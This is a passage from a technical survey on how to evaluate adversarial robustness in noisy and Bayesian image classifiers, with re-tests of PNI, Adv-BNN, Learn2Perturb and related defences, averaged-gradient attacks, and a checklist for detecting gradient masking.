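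Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues proved that the average gradient vanishes in an idealised limit, but numerical problems weakened the attack more visibly in their experiments. Their networks produced very large logits. If the correct class's logit is 110 above the next largest, the other probabilities are around $10^{-48}$ or smaller, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD stays at its starting point. To avoid this, Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while making the adversarial images, then tested those images on the original network. They also removed the extra softmax and used the gradient of the average prediction's loss instead of averaging separate gradients.

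The corrected attack almost completely broke the networks on MNIST. HMC in the table is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

| Network | Attack | Reported accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD, 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Factorised Gaussian | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Factorised Gaussian | PGD, 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Feng and colleagues did not dispute the theorem itself. Their results mean that the high scores had not come from the effect it describes.

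In a third project, Zhang and colleagues added a training penalty to make a BNN more robust. Their attack took the gradient from one randomly chosen network, although the BNN's prediction was an average over networks. The PGD step size was 10,000 according to the audit and 100,000 in the code it reprints. With steps that large, every update moves each pixel value to one edge of the allowed range, so the attack cannot make small corrections. Feng and colleagues instead used 20 weight draws and a step of one tenth of the radius, which lowered accuracy under 15-step PGD from 11.38% to 4.22% at a radius of 0.16 on MNIST.

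The remaining case is Smith and Gal's detector, which used a BNN's uncertainty to separate adversarial photographs of cats and dogs from clean ones. Their code left batch normalisation in training mode, which rescales each image using the mean and variance of its batch. Because the code processed clean, noisy and adversarial images separately, the detector could pick up differences between batches instead of signs of an attack. The code also clipped noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although their pixel values ran up to 255, and this erased most of their content. After Feng and colleagues fixed these errors, detection was no better than chance.

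Their first corrected attack on this network had shrinking gradients, so they started a second attack from adversarial images made with the network's randomness switched off. The second attack lowered accuracy to 2%. The noise-free network again gave a better attack direction than the random one.

Feng and colleagues also tested two other kinds of BNN on CIFAR-10 besides the factorised Gaussian one described earlier. These are the results for a ResNet-18 at 8/255:

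| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.46% | 23.95% | 4.74% |
| Dropout kept on at test time | 94.12% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
| Factorised Gaussian | 94.75% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational inference | 93.48% | 43.85% | 5.18% |

The last method fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. It looked almost 20 points more robust than the ordinary network under FGSM, but the difference was less than half a point under PGD. An evaluator who used only FGSM, a one-step attack, would have wrongly concluded that the Bayesian method was much more robust.

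These errors can affect adversarially trained networks too. Feng and colleagues found both the double softmax and the averaged gradients in code by Wicker and colleagues, who train BNNs for certified robustness. For an HMC network on clothing images, that code gave about 40% robust accuracy, while Feng and colleagues expected around 6% after corrections.

### Planting an adversarial example

All the tests so far look for suspicious results. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed giving the attack a problem with a known answer. For each test image, they keep the network's layers up to the last one and replace the last layer with a new two-class classifier:

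1. Sample points well inside the allowed range around the image, and other points on its boundary.
2. Run both groups through the network and record the features that enter the last layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups perfectly, and skip the image if this is impossible.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier.

Every boundary point is now an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that fails to find one is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues also try random points, using about as many queries as the attack. If random points succeed nearly as often as the attack, the planted problem was too easy to test it.

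Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the attacks used in the original evaluations failed it for 11 of them. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the remaining two.

The test needs one change for a random network, because the network's features differ from draw to draw. The evaluator should train the new classifier on features from many draws, then confirm that it gives the planted points the intended label on most new draws. An attack that passes this test could still fail on the real classifier, whose adversarial examples may be harder to find.

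Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated several of the simpler checks. To detect unstable losses, they sample 100 points extremely close to the image and compute

$$V(x) = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at the image and $L_i$ the loss at each nearby point. A value of 10% or more triggers a warning, and the suggested remedy is to average over the randomness. On a network with internal noise, the evaluator can also repeat the unchanged image 100 times, which separates the effect of the noise from that of a jagged loss.

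Pintor and colleagues also found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image, even when only an earlier one had fooled the network. For a random network, the attack should keep the image with the highest average loss over fresh draws of its noise or weights. They too warned that a stronger attack may exist even if no indicator is triggered.

### A sequence of checks

For a network with trained noise, the checks below start with the mistakes that are quickest to find. They combine the tests above with advice from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and the audit by Feng and colleagues.

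1. Record the size of the gradient at every attack step, and the share of its entries that are exactly zero. Vanishing values point to a saturated softmax or a numerical error. Remove any second softmax and compute the logarithm of the average probability directly from log-probabilities. If the gradients still vanish, divide the logits by a constant while making the images.
2. Keep the noise on but fix the normalisation layers. In many libraries a single switch controls both dropout and batch normalisation, so one may be wrong when the other is right. Two runs on the same image should give different scores. With the noise off, an image's score should not depend on the other images in its batch. If it does, batch statistics are leaking into the result.
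3. Make adversarial images on the noise-free network and test them with the noise on. Count the images that this attack breaks and the averaged-gradient attack does not. More than a few suggest that noise is masking the gradient. Use the transferred images as starting points for the main attack, and repeat the test with images from the matched baseline.
4. Fix one noise draw and use it for both the attack and the prediction. The network is now deterministic, so ordinary PGD should work about as well as it does on other adversarially trained networks. Unusually high accuracy means that something other than randomness is blocking the attack. If PGD succeeds, let the network choose among two draws, then five, then more, and watch where accuracy starts to rise. Lucas and colleagues point out that a fixed draw also allows a brute-force search of the area around an image, which is a useful check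 on PGD.
5. Increase the radius until accuracy reaches zero. A curve that flattens early, as WCA's did, indicates an attack that is stuck. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.
6. Plot accuracy against $T$, using the doubling procedure from the previous section. If accuracy keeps falling, the current score is too high. This is the only check on the list that directly measures the weakness of a single-draw attack.

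The evaluator should run every check on the same images, so that attacks can be compared image by image and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. If a BNN will also flag uncertain predictions, Feng and colleagues recommend attacking its uncertainty too. Their PGD+ attack uses 40 steps to cause an error and another 40 to raise the network's confidence in its answer. Arce and colleagues included PGD+ in their 2025 tests. After any change to the attack, the evaluator should repeat the checks from the first one, because a new loss or a rescaled logit can introduce a new numerical fault.

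## How much of the reported gain survives

PNI and Adv-BNN both beat adversarial training under single-draw attacks. Other researchers have since attacked both with averaged gradients. In two re-tests, one of Adv-BNN on STL-10 and one of PNI on ImageNet, the noisy networks were no more robust than their baselines. The results are less clear on CIFAR-10, which most of the original experiments used. Adv-BNN seems to keep about half of its gain there, though the attacks used to measure this have problems.

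### The share of the gain lost

For a noisy network, let $A_1$ be its accuracy under a single-draw attack and $A_T$ its accuracy under an averaged-gradient attack. Let $B$ be the accuracy of the matched baseline under ordinary PGD at the same radius. The share of the gain lost is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_T}{A_1 - B}.$$

Suppose a noisy network has 50% accuracy under the single-draw attack and 43% under the averaged attack, while the baseline, the same network without noise, has 40%. The single-draw result suggests a gain of ten percentage points, but the averaged attack removes seven of them, or 70% of the gain. If it removed 100%, the noisy network would only match the baseline, and if it removed more than 100%, the noisy network would be less robust than the baseline.

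The measure becomes erratic when the original gain is small. If a network gains 0.2 points and then loses two, the share lost is 1,000%, although the network ends only 1.8 points below the baseline. It is therefore best to give the remaining difference, $A_T - B$, as well.

The gain and the share lost are accurate only if the baseline is fair. A poorly tuned baseline makes $B$ too low, which exaggerates the gain and understates the share lost. A weak attack on the baseline makes $B$ too high and has the opposite effect. Averaging gradients can't strengthen that attack, because a deterministic network gives the same gradient every time for the same input, but an evaluator can use the extra computation for more steps and restarts.

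### Adv-BNN on STL-10

Zimmermann first reproduced Liu and colleagues' STL-10 results for Adv-BNN, using their released code and trained networks. He then attacked the same network with averaged gradients for 150 steps, beyond which more steps did not strengthen the attack. He also retuned the adversarial training of the ordinary network and got a more robust baseline than the one in the Adv-BNN paper.

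| STL-10 | Clean | ε = 0.035 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, original | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN, single-draw attack | 59.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged attack | 59.9% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Share lost, original baseline | | 72% | 89% |
| Share lost, retuned baseline | | 104% | 121% |

The better attack, which uses averaging, removed most of Adv-BNN's reported gain, and retuning the baseline removed the rest. At a radius of 0.035, averaging cut Adv-BNN's lead over the original baseline from 10.2 points to 2.9, and retuning the baseline then put Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind. At 0.07, averaging cut the lead from 14.1 points to 1.6, and retuning put Adv-BNN 2.2 points behind.

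The retuned baseline is more robust than the original, but its clean accuracy is 9.3 points lower than the original's and 6.0 points lower than Adv-BNN's. A fairer comparison would use a baseline with the same clean accuracy as Adv-BNN. Linear interpolation between the two baselines suggests that such a network would have about 28.5% accuracy under attack at radius 0.035 and 8.4% at 0.07. Adv-BNN would then lead by about two points at 0.035 and almost nothing at 0.07. But this is a rough estimate from two networks, and Liu and colleagues tested the original baseline with only 20 PGD steps.

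Zimmermann found no strong evidence of higher robustness. That seems right for the smaller radius, where the difference of 0.3 points is less than the standard error of about half a point on the full test set of 8,000 images. He did not report how much accuracy varies between training runs, so the deficit at the larger radius could also be partly due to chance. When he retrained Adv-BNN against averaged gradients, it did slightly better than the baseline, but he thought the choice of hyperparameters might explain the difference.

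He also did not state how many draws he used for each gradient or show results for different numbers of draws, so a stronger attack might lower the figures further. The averaged attack by Doan and colleagues gave results within about a point of his STL-10 figures at both radii.

Because of problems in the published code, Zimmermann's re-test left out CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143, where Adv-BNN's reported gains were largest (14.3 and 16.3 points). Liu and colleagues seem not to have published a reply.

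His attack is now easy to run because *Torchattacks* (2020), a PyTorch library of attacks, includes it as EOTPGD. The documentation's example averages ten draws but takes only two steps, so anyone who copies those settings will get a very weak attack.

### PNI on ImageNet

Popovic and colleagues tested PNI on images much larger than those in CIFAR-10. They chose 100 ImageNet classes at random and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch for 150 epochs, with and without noise. They added the noise to either the weights or the layer outputs, with one coefficient per layer, per channel or per weight. They attacked each network at its training radius using ten-step PGD with five restarts. The stronger version of the attack averaged over 25 noise draws at each step.

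| Radius | Noise | Clean | Single draw | Averaged | Difference from baseline | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | None (baseline) | 82.90% | 65.44% | | | |
| | Weights, per layer | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% | −2.7 | 157% |
| | Weights, per channel | 84.50% | 68.92% | 60.02% | −5.4 | 256% |
| | Weights, per weight | 83.18% | 68.74% | 61.70% | −3.7 | 213% |
| | Outputs, per layer | 85.06% | 66.74% | 59.04% | −6.4 | 592% |
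| | Outputs, per channel | 85.20% | 66.64% | 59.08% | −6.4 | 630% |
| 4/255 | None (baseline) | 78.12% | 50.94% | | | |
| | Weights, per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% | −6.4 | 167% |
| | Weights, per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% | −8.3 | 188% |
| | Weights, per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% | −2.9 | 124% |
| | Outputs, per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% | −8.3 | 299% |
| | Outputs, per channel | 81.92% | 55.92% | 43.34% | −7.6 | 253% |

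All ten noisy networks beat their baseline under the single-draw attack but fell below it under the averaged one. The shares around 600% come from networks that had gained just over a point. Averaging removed 7 to 9 points at the smaller radius and 12 to 18 at the larger one.

The result also held for DeiT-S, a transformer about as large as a ResNet-50. Popovic and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained copy for 20 epochs on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, adding noise only to the weights of one fully connected layer in each block. With one noise coefficient per layer, averaging the attack over five noise draws reduced accuracy from 44.84% to 40.60% at 2/255, against a baseline of 42.33%, and from 31.07% to 25.90% at 4/255, against 27.24%. These drops equal 169% and 135% of the original gains over the baseline. The versions with one coefficient per channel or per weight ended 1.1 to 1.4 points below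 the baseline. Because the attack averaged only five draws, these networks may be less robust than the figures suggest.

A gain remained in some tests with FGSM, the one-step attack. With averaged gradients, all six noisy transformers beat their baselines by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and the ResNet-50 with per-weight coefficients scored 62.86% against its baseline's 61.72% at 4/255. But all seven networks did worse than their baselines under the ten-step attack, which lowers accuracy much further, and an attacker with access to the weights has no reason to stop after one step.

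PNI raised clean accuracy in every configuration, by as much as 4.4 points. Networks trained at a smaller radius usually show the same combination of higher clean accuracy and lower robustness. Noise could have this effect if it weakens the attack during training as well as testing, so that the network learns from milder adversarial examples. A baseline with equally high clean accuracy might then be no more robust than PNI. But this can't explain the whole deficit, because at 2/255 the per-layer and per-weight versions of weight noise were 2.7 and 3.7 points less robust than the baseline, even though their clean accuracy was within 0.3 points of the baseline's.

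Rakin and colleagues trained their original networks on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD and an equal mixture of clean and attacked images. To save computation, Popovic and colleagues instead used a fast form of adversarial training that takes a single gradient step from a random starting point. PNI might have done better with the slower method. The experiment is good evidence about the noise layer in general, but it does not establish what happened in the original networks. Popovic and colleagues also gave only one figure for each setting, with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs.

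### Why the five signs are not enough

The PNI re-test was mainly meant to check how far researchers can trust the five warning signs of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues had proposed them as things to look for, but Popovic and colleagues cited eight papers that treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. The eight included the papers on PNI, Learn2Perturb and weight-covariance alignment.

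Rakin and colleagues had reported that PNI shows none of the five signs, yet its lead disappeared in the new tests once the attack averaged its gradients. This one counterexample is enough to show that a defence can pass all five checks even when its whole advantage comes from noise in the attacker's gradient, as in the one-pixel example in the previous section.

Rakin and colleagues ran the five checks on CIFAR-10 networks, and Popovic and colleagues relied on those results instead of repeating the checks on their ImageNet networks. The figures Popovic and colleagues report do cover the first check. Their ResNet-50 with per-layer weight noise had 77.60% accuracy under single-draw FGSM and 70.26% under single-draw PGD at 2/255, so the iterative attack was stronger, as it should be. The other checks probably would not have exposed the problem, but nobody seems to have run them on these networks.

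Popovic and colleagues recommended adding an averaged-gradient attack to the list, but warned that even the longer list might miss some forms of gradient masking.

### Re-tests on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 results come mostly from researchers who were proposing new defences and used PNI and Adv-BNN for comparison. Lee, Kim and Lee (2021) report the most detailed results in *GradDiv*. They trained VGG-16 networks and attacked them at 8/255 with 50-step PGD, using one noise draw for the whole attack, a fresh draw at each step, or ten draws at each step. The last row of the table counts an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack they tried, including several besides PGD.

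| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Adversarial training | PNI | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.8% | 81.2% | 75.8% |
| One draw for the whole attack | 37.4% | 44.1% | 66.3% |
| Fresh draw at each step | 37.4% | 37.6% | 50.3% |
| Ten draws at each step | 37.4% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| All attacks combined | 35.4% | 34.8% | 43.0% |

PNI led by only 0.2 points under the single-draw attack and trailed by 1.8 points under the averaged one. With one fixed draw for the whole attack, PNI would have appeared to gain nearly seven points.

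Adv-BNN lost 54% of its gain and kept a lead of 6.0 points, or 7.5 points against all attacks combined. The averaged result from Doan and colleagues, measured at the slightly larger radius of 0.035, also gives a 54% loss when compared with the original Adv-BNN figures, but nobody had retuned the baseline in that comparison.

The attacks by Lee and colleagues may still have been too weak. Adv-BNN kept 59.7% accuracy under Auto-PGD with averaged gradients, but only 51.2% under FGSM with averaged gradients, which takes a single step. An iterative attack that does worse than a one-step attack is the first of the five warning signs. On the deterministic baseline, Auto-PGD worked slightly better than PGD. For random self-ensemble, averaging ten draws raised accuracy under PGD from 22.7% to 39.7%, although averaging is meant to strengthen the attack.

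Lee and colleagues also modified the Adv-BNN network, reducing the KL term to a fiftieth of its full strength and doubling the prior's standard deviation to 0.1. They chose these values to match the performance that Liu and colleagues had reported. Clean accuracy was three points below that of adversarial training. The remaining six-point lead has therefore been shown only against this attack.

How much Adv-BNN loses also depends on the radius. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Doan and colleagues, the share lost was 43% at a radius of 0.015, 54% at 0.035, 93% at 0.055 and 127% at 0.07. Lee and colleagues found an even sharper change on MNIST, where they trained at a radius of 0.3 and attacked with 20 draws per step:

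| MNIST | ε = 0.30 | ε = 0.32 | ε = 0.34 | ε = 0.36 | ε = 0.38 | ε = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 94.9% | 86.4% | 50.3% | 26.6% | 12.4% | 3.5% |
| Adv-BNN | 93.8% | 90.0% | 73.6% | 25.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

Adv-BNN was one point behind at the training radius, 23 points ahead at 0.34 and ten points behind at 0.38. A test at only one radius could therefore show a large gain or a large loss, depending on the radius. Increasing the number of draws from five to 20 mattered much less, lowering Adv-BNN's accuracy by at most three points at any radius.

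The most favourable results come from the Learn2Perturb paper. Jeddi and colleagues averaged 80 draws per step on CIFAR-10 but did not name the network they attacked. In the table, we assume it was the ResNet-18, for which they reported 43.9% accuracy under PGD with adversarial training.

| Defence | Single draw, ResNet-18 | Averaged | Share lost if the network is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.42% | 48.65% | 14% |
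| Adv-BNN | 53.62% | 51.19% | 25% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.06% | 53.34% | 22% |

Jeddi and colleagues concluded that none of the three methods relied on obfuscated gradients, and noted that Learn2Perturb also passes the five checks. But their standard PGD test takes only seven steps, and they mentioned no change to that number for the averaged version. Even a good gradient can't do much in so few steps if the loss surface is complicated. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, averaging also lowered PNI's accuracy by only two points, but 50 single-draw steps had already removed nearly all of its lead. Rakin and colleagues had reported that their own networks stayed ahead of adversarial training even at 100 steps, and nobody has explained the disagreement.

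Retraining Adv-BNN was also difficult. On a ResNet-20, Jeddi and colleagues got 65.8% clean accuracy with a standard deviation of almost six points, compared with 83.8% for adversarial training. With 1.5 times as many channels, Adv-BNN scored 28.1% under single-draw PGD, far below the 42.0% that Rakin and colleagues had reported for adversarial training on a network of that size. With four times as many channels, it scored 52.6%, about six points above adversarial training. Jeddi and colleagues took this as a sign that Bayesian networks need careful design for each architecture. The results also mean that Adv-BNN's gain can vanish even under an attack that doesn't average gradients over several weight draws.

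### Smoothing the loss surface as well

Averaging over noise draws gives a precise gradient at one image. If the loss surface is rough, even a perfect gradient at that image is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Eustratiadis and colleagues therefore averaged over nearby images too. With $n$ random points around the current image and $T$ noise draws at each, their attack follows the sign of

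$$\hat g = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_x L\big(f(x+\eta_i; w, z_t), y\big), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal N(0, s^2 I).$$

This estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the loss. The amount of blur, $s$, needs tuning because if it is too small, all the points have nearly the same gradient as the original image, and if it is too large, the points are too different to be informative. Eustratiadis and colleagues used $s = 0.05$ on normalised images and 16 points with 16 draws each, so every step took 256 gradients.

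They retrained PNI and Learn2Perturb on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ran ten-step attacks at 8/255:

| Attack | PNI | Learn2Perturb |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 50.6% | 58.9% |
| Averaging over 16 noise draws | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| Averaging over 16 nearby images | 48.7% | 55.0% |
| Both | 34.8% | 47.2% |

Averaging over noise alone lowered PNI's accuracy by 1.5 points, close to what Jeddi and colleagues and Lee and colleagues had found. Combining it with smoothing lowered accuracy by 15.8 points. Neither method alone matched the combination, even with 32 samples, so more noise draws could not replace the smoothing. An evaluator who raised $T$ until accuracy leveled off would have stopped at about 49% accuracy and missed a further drop of 14 points.

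Longer attacks reduced accuracy much more. With 100 steps and no smoothing, PNI's accuracy was 31.4% and Learn2Perturb's was 20.5%. Smoothing lowered these figures to 13.7% and 18.2%. Without smoothing, Learn2Perturb did worse than PNI under the longer attack, although its paper had reported it well ahead.

Eustratiadis and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained baseline, so we can't calculate from their figures what share of the gain is lost. The 43.9% that Jeddi and colleagues reported for a ResNet-18 can serve as a rough baseline. Under the combined ten-step attack, PNI falls below it and Learn2Perturb stays slightly above it. At 100 steps both are far below it, and a sound adversarially trained network would not lose nearly as much from the extra steps. The Mądry network, for example, fell only from 50.0% at seven steps to 45.8% at 20.

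The lowest figures may reflect the retrained networks as much as the defences. PNI kept 34.8% in Lee and colleagues' tests even with all attacks combined, more than twice the 13.7% here. Neither group tried the other's attack on its own network, so a better attack and a weaker network could both have contributed to the lower figure.

Plots of the loss support the rough-surface explanation. For PNI and Learn2Perturb, the loss near a test image rises and falls irregularly. Eustratiadis and colleagues made the same kind of plot for the nine highest-scoring defences on RobustBench and found smooth surfaces.

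### PNI compared with hand-set noise

*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Dziedzic and Krishnan, tests whether learned noise works better than hand-set noise, using a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. It compares adversarial training, PNI on the weights, random self-ensemble, and random self-ensemble combined with adversarial training. To account for the randomness, it uses a C&W attack adapted to noisy networks, and PGD with averaged gradients and up to 1,000 steps.

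Under C&W, PNI did about as well as adversarial training at most distortion levels and slightly better at high ones. Random self-ensemble did better than adversarial training under C&W but worse under PGD, the attack used in adversarial training. Combining hand-set noise with adversarial training worked best and beat PNI in most cases. Dziedzic and Krishnan published the comparison as curves without a table, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the gain survives.

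They attributed the advantage of hand-set noise to where it was added and how much was added. Their networks had about ten times as many activations as weights, and the activations' standard deviation was about ten times as large, which leaves room for much more noise. When they learned the noise on the activations, as PNI does, training usually reduced it too far and the network became much less robust. The results for the reward-only version of Learn2Perturb are consistent with this.

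More noise also makes the attacker's gradient harder to estimate, so the gain from the best combination is open to the same doubt as PNI's. For random self-ensemble without adversarial training, averaging the gradient over ten noise draws lowered accuracy under PGD by about 10%, and further draws added little. Dziedzic and Krishnan inferred that averaging helps the attacker somewhat but does not recover fully useful gradients. They did not try smoothing the loss, which finally ended PNI's plateau in later tests by Eustratiadis and colleagues.

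## Training against averaged gradients, and later designs

Several noisy networks were less robust than their baselines when re-tested with averaged gradients. If the noise had only hidden adversarial examples from single-draw attacks, these networks would have matched their baselines. The noise may therefore also have harmed training, by weakening the attack that produces the training images.

### Weak attacks during training

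PNI and Adv-BNN both train on images from a single-draw attack. In the earlier one-pixel example, such an attack moves the pixel value only 47% of the way to the edge of the allowed range. At a training radius of 8/255, such pixels would change by about 3.8/255, much as if the network were training at a smaller radius. That would explain the higher clean accuracy and lower robustness that Popovic and colleagues found in all 16 of their PNI networks.

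This explanation is an inference, because none of those experiments measured how strong the training attack was. If it is right, a stronger training attack should lower clean accuracy and raise accuracy under averaged attacks.

Zimmermann came closest to testing this. He retrained Adv-BNN on STL-10 with averaged gradients in the training attack:

| STL-10 | Clean | ε = 0.035, single draw | ε = 0.035, averaged | ε = 0.07, single draw | ε = 0.07, averaged |
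|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | | 10.8% | |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged training attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The results went in the predicted direction. Clean accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while accuracy under the averaged attack rose by 0.9 points at a radius of 0.035 and by 4.8 at 0.07. The retrained network has almost the same clean accuracy as the retuned baseline, so the two are easy to compare. Adv-BNN leads by 0.6 points at the smaller radius and by 2.6 at the larger one.

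Zimmermann cautioned that this small advantage may not be significant and could come from the choice of hyperparameters. The 0.6-point lead is about the size of the sampling error. The 2.6-point lead is about five standard errors if he used all 8,000 test images, but he gave results for only one network of each type. The radius of 0.07 is also more than twice the radius Liu and colleagues used in training.

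Retraining did not make the single-draw attack more reliable. At 0.035, the attack overstated accuracy by 7.3 points before retraining and 7.0 points after. At 0.07, the gap seems to have grown from 12.5 to 17.8 points, but the single-draw figure of 31.2% may be a copying error, since the adjacent table entry is identical.

### Token-consistent layers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2021) added noise to these tokens by multiplying each channel, inside every block, by a random factor between $1-\Delta$ and $1+\Delta$. They used the same factors for all the tokens of an image and set $\Delta$ by hand.

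They fine-tuned DeiT-S, the transformer from the PNI re-test, with fast adversarial training, then attacked it using ten-step PGD with five restarts. The averaged version used five draws per step. In the table, every noisy network averages its predictions over 50 draws.

| Noise | Clean, 2/255 | Single draw | Averaged | Clean, 4/255 | Single draw | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.61% | 42.33% | 42.33% | 65.04% | 27.24% | 27.24% |
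| Δ = 0.1 | 71.84% | 42.91% | 42.53% | 65.29% | 27.86% | 27.46% |
| Δ = 0.5 | 73.73% | 46.21% | 41.64% | 68.65% | 31.47% | 26.58% |
| Δ = 1.0 | 73.83% | 49.32% | 39.58% | 70.47% | 36.38% | 24.92% |

The networks with the strongest noise score 7.0 and 9.1 points above the adversarially trained baseline under the single-draw attack, but 2.8 and 2.3 points below it under the averaged attack. Only the weakest noise still gives a gain under the averaged attack, and that gain is 0.2 points, about one standard error on 50,000 images. Popovic and colleagues conceded that neither their layers nor PNI did significantly better than the baseline under this attack. An attack with more than five draws might lower the noisy networks' scores further.

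The table also supports the idea that noise weakens the training attack. At both radii, clean accuracy rises and accuracy under the averaged attack falls as the noise grows. In adversarial training, noise with $\Delta = 1.0$ raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points at 2/255 and by 5.4 at 4/255, most likely because it made the training images easier to classify. Noise can also improve clean accuracy by preventing overfitting, but when Popovic and colleagues trained on clean images, the same noise lowered accuracy from 79.61% to 77.75%.

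### Adversarially trained random transformations

Sitawarin and colleagues also tried a stronger attack in training, with less success. Their defence applies a random series of transformations to each image, and their best attack had reduced its accuracy on Imagenette to 6.3%. They then trained the defence against that attack, using 50 steps per image, five times the usual number, and called the result AdvRT. The table gives accuracy at 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

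| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41% | 0.00% | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| AdvRT | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |

On Imagenette, the extra training gained 2.3 points and left the network 28 points behind ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it gained 11.4 points, but the network was still 4.0 points behind the deterministic one and had slightly lower clean accuracy. In the abstract of an earlier workshop version, Sitawarin and colleagues wrote that AdvRT is no more robust than the original defence, which is roughly true of Imagenette. In the conference abstract they described the same results as a large gain, which is true only of CIFAR-10.

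They thought the training attack was too weak. Ten PGD steps are nearly as effective as the best known attack on a deterministic network, but their attack on random transformations needs more than 1,000 steps before accuracy starts to level off. The clean accuracies on Imagenette fit this explanation. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 17 points for the deterministic network but by only 0.2 for the random one, so the 50-step attack probably gave the random network few hard images to learn from.

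This account is hard to refute because one can always blame a failure on a training attack that was still too weak. A better experiment would be to train the same noisy network with 1, 5 and 25 draws per step, then compare each version with a baseline of equal clean accuracy. Zimmermann retrained the network with only one setting and did not state the number of draws.

### The cost of averaging during training

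With $K$ attack steps and $T$ draws per step, the training attack takes $TK$ gradient calculations for every weight update, and the update itself takes one more. Adv-BNN uses ten steps, so the total is 11 calculations with one draw, 51 with five and 251 with 25. Training with 25 draws therefore takes about 23 times as much computation as training with one, and training with 1,000 steps and ten draws takes about 900 times as much. Sitawarin and colleagues judged that even 1,000-step training would take too much computation to try.

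When the number of gradient calculations is fixed, taking more steps means averaging over fewer random draws at each step. Ten calculations allow ten steps with one draw each or two steps with five draws each. The second option gives better gradients but leaves the attack little chance to change direction.

The matched baseline, an adversarially trained network without noise, should be trained with the same amount of computation. Its 250 gradient calculations per update could go toward more attack steps and restarts, or toward a larger network. If a noisy network does better only after 23 times as much training computation, the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the noise.

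### Weight-covariance alignment

Weight-covariance alignment (WCA) avoids this extra computation because it trains only on clean images. Eustratiadis and colleagues measured its original score of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 by averaging gradients over 50 draws per step. They compared WCA with an undefended network, so the score doesn't show whether it beats adversarial training.

Lee and colleagues suspected gradient masking from the original results, and the later attack that also smooths the loss cut WCA's accuracy to 37.6%. Jeddi and colleagues reported 43.9% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under seven-step PGD. WCA therefore no longer leads adversarial training in robustness, although its clean accuracy is much higher. The group that invented WCA also ran the later attack, which makes the lower figure more credible than most re-tests by competitors. The drop also means that 50 draws per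 step were not enough to expose the weakness.

### GradDiv: scattering the gradients

Lee and colleagues designed GradDiv (gradient diversity) to resist averaged-gradient attacks and applied it to Adv-BNN. GradDiv adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients from different draws point in similar directions.

Write $g_z = \nabla_x L(f(x; w, z), y)$ for the gradient under draw $z$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the expected loss rises by about

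$$\delta^\top\, \mathbb{E}_z[g_z].$$

The averaged gradient is therefore the best local direction for an attacker. If the gradients from different draws largely cancel, their average is short, and no small step raises the expected loss much. Lee and colleagues measured the cancellation by the mean resultant length,

$$\rho = \Big\| \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\frac{g_z}{\|g_z\|_2}\Big] \Big\|_2,$$

which is 1 when all the gradients point the same way and 0 when their directions cancel.

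They also tested how accurate an attacker's gradient has to be. They rotated PGD's gradient by a chosen angle at every step, and the increase in loss fell roughly in proportion to the cosine of the angle. The attack failed as the angle approached 90°, but a roughly correct gradient can still fool a network.

Three different penalties are available, each computed from three sampled gradients per image:

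- GradDiv-mean penalises the average cosine between pairs of gradients.
- GradDiv-κ fits a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian for directions, and penalises its concentration.
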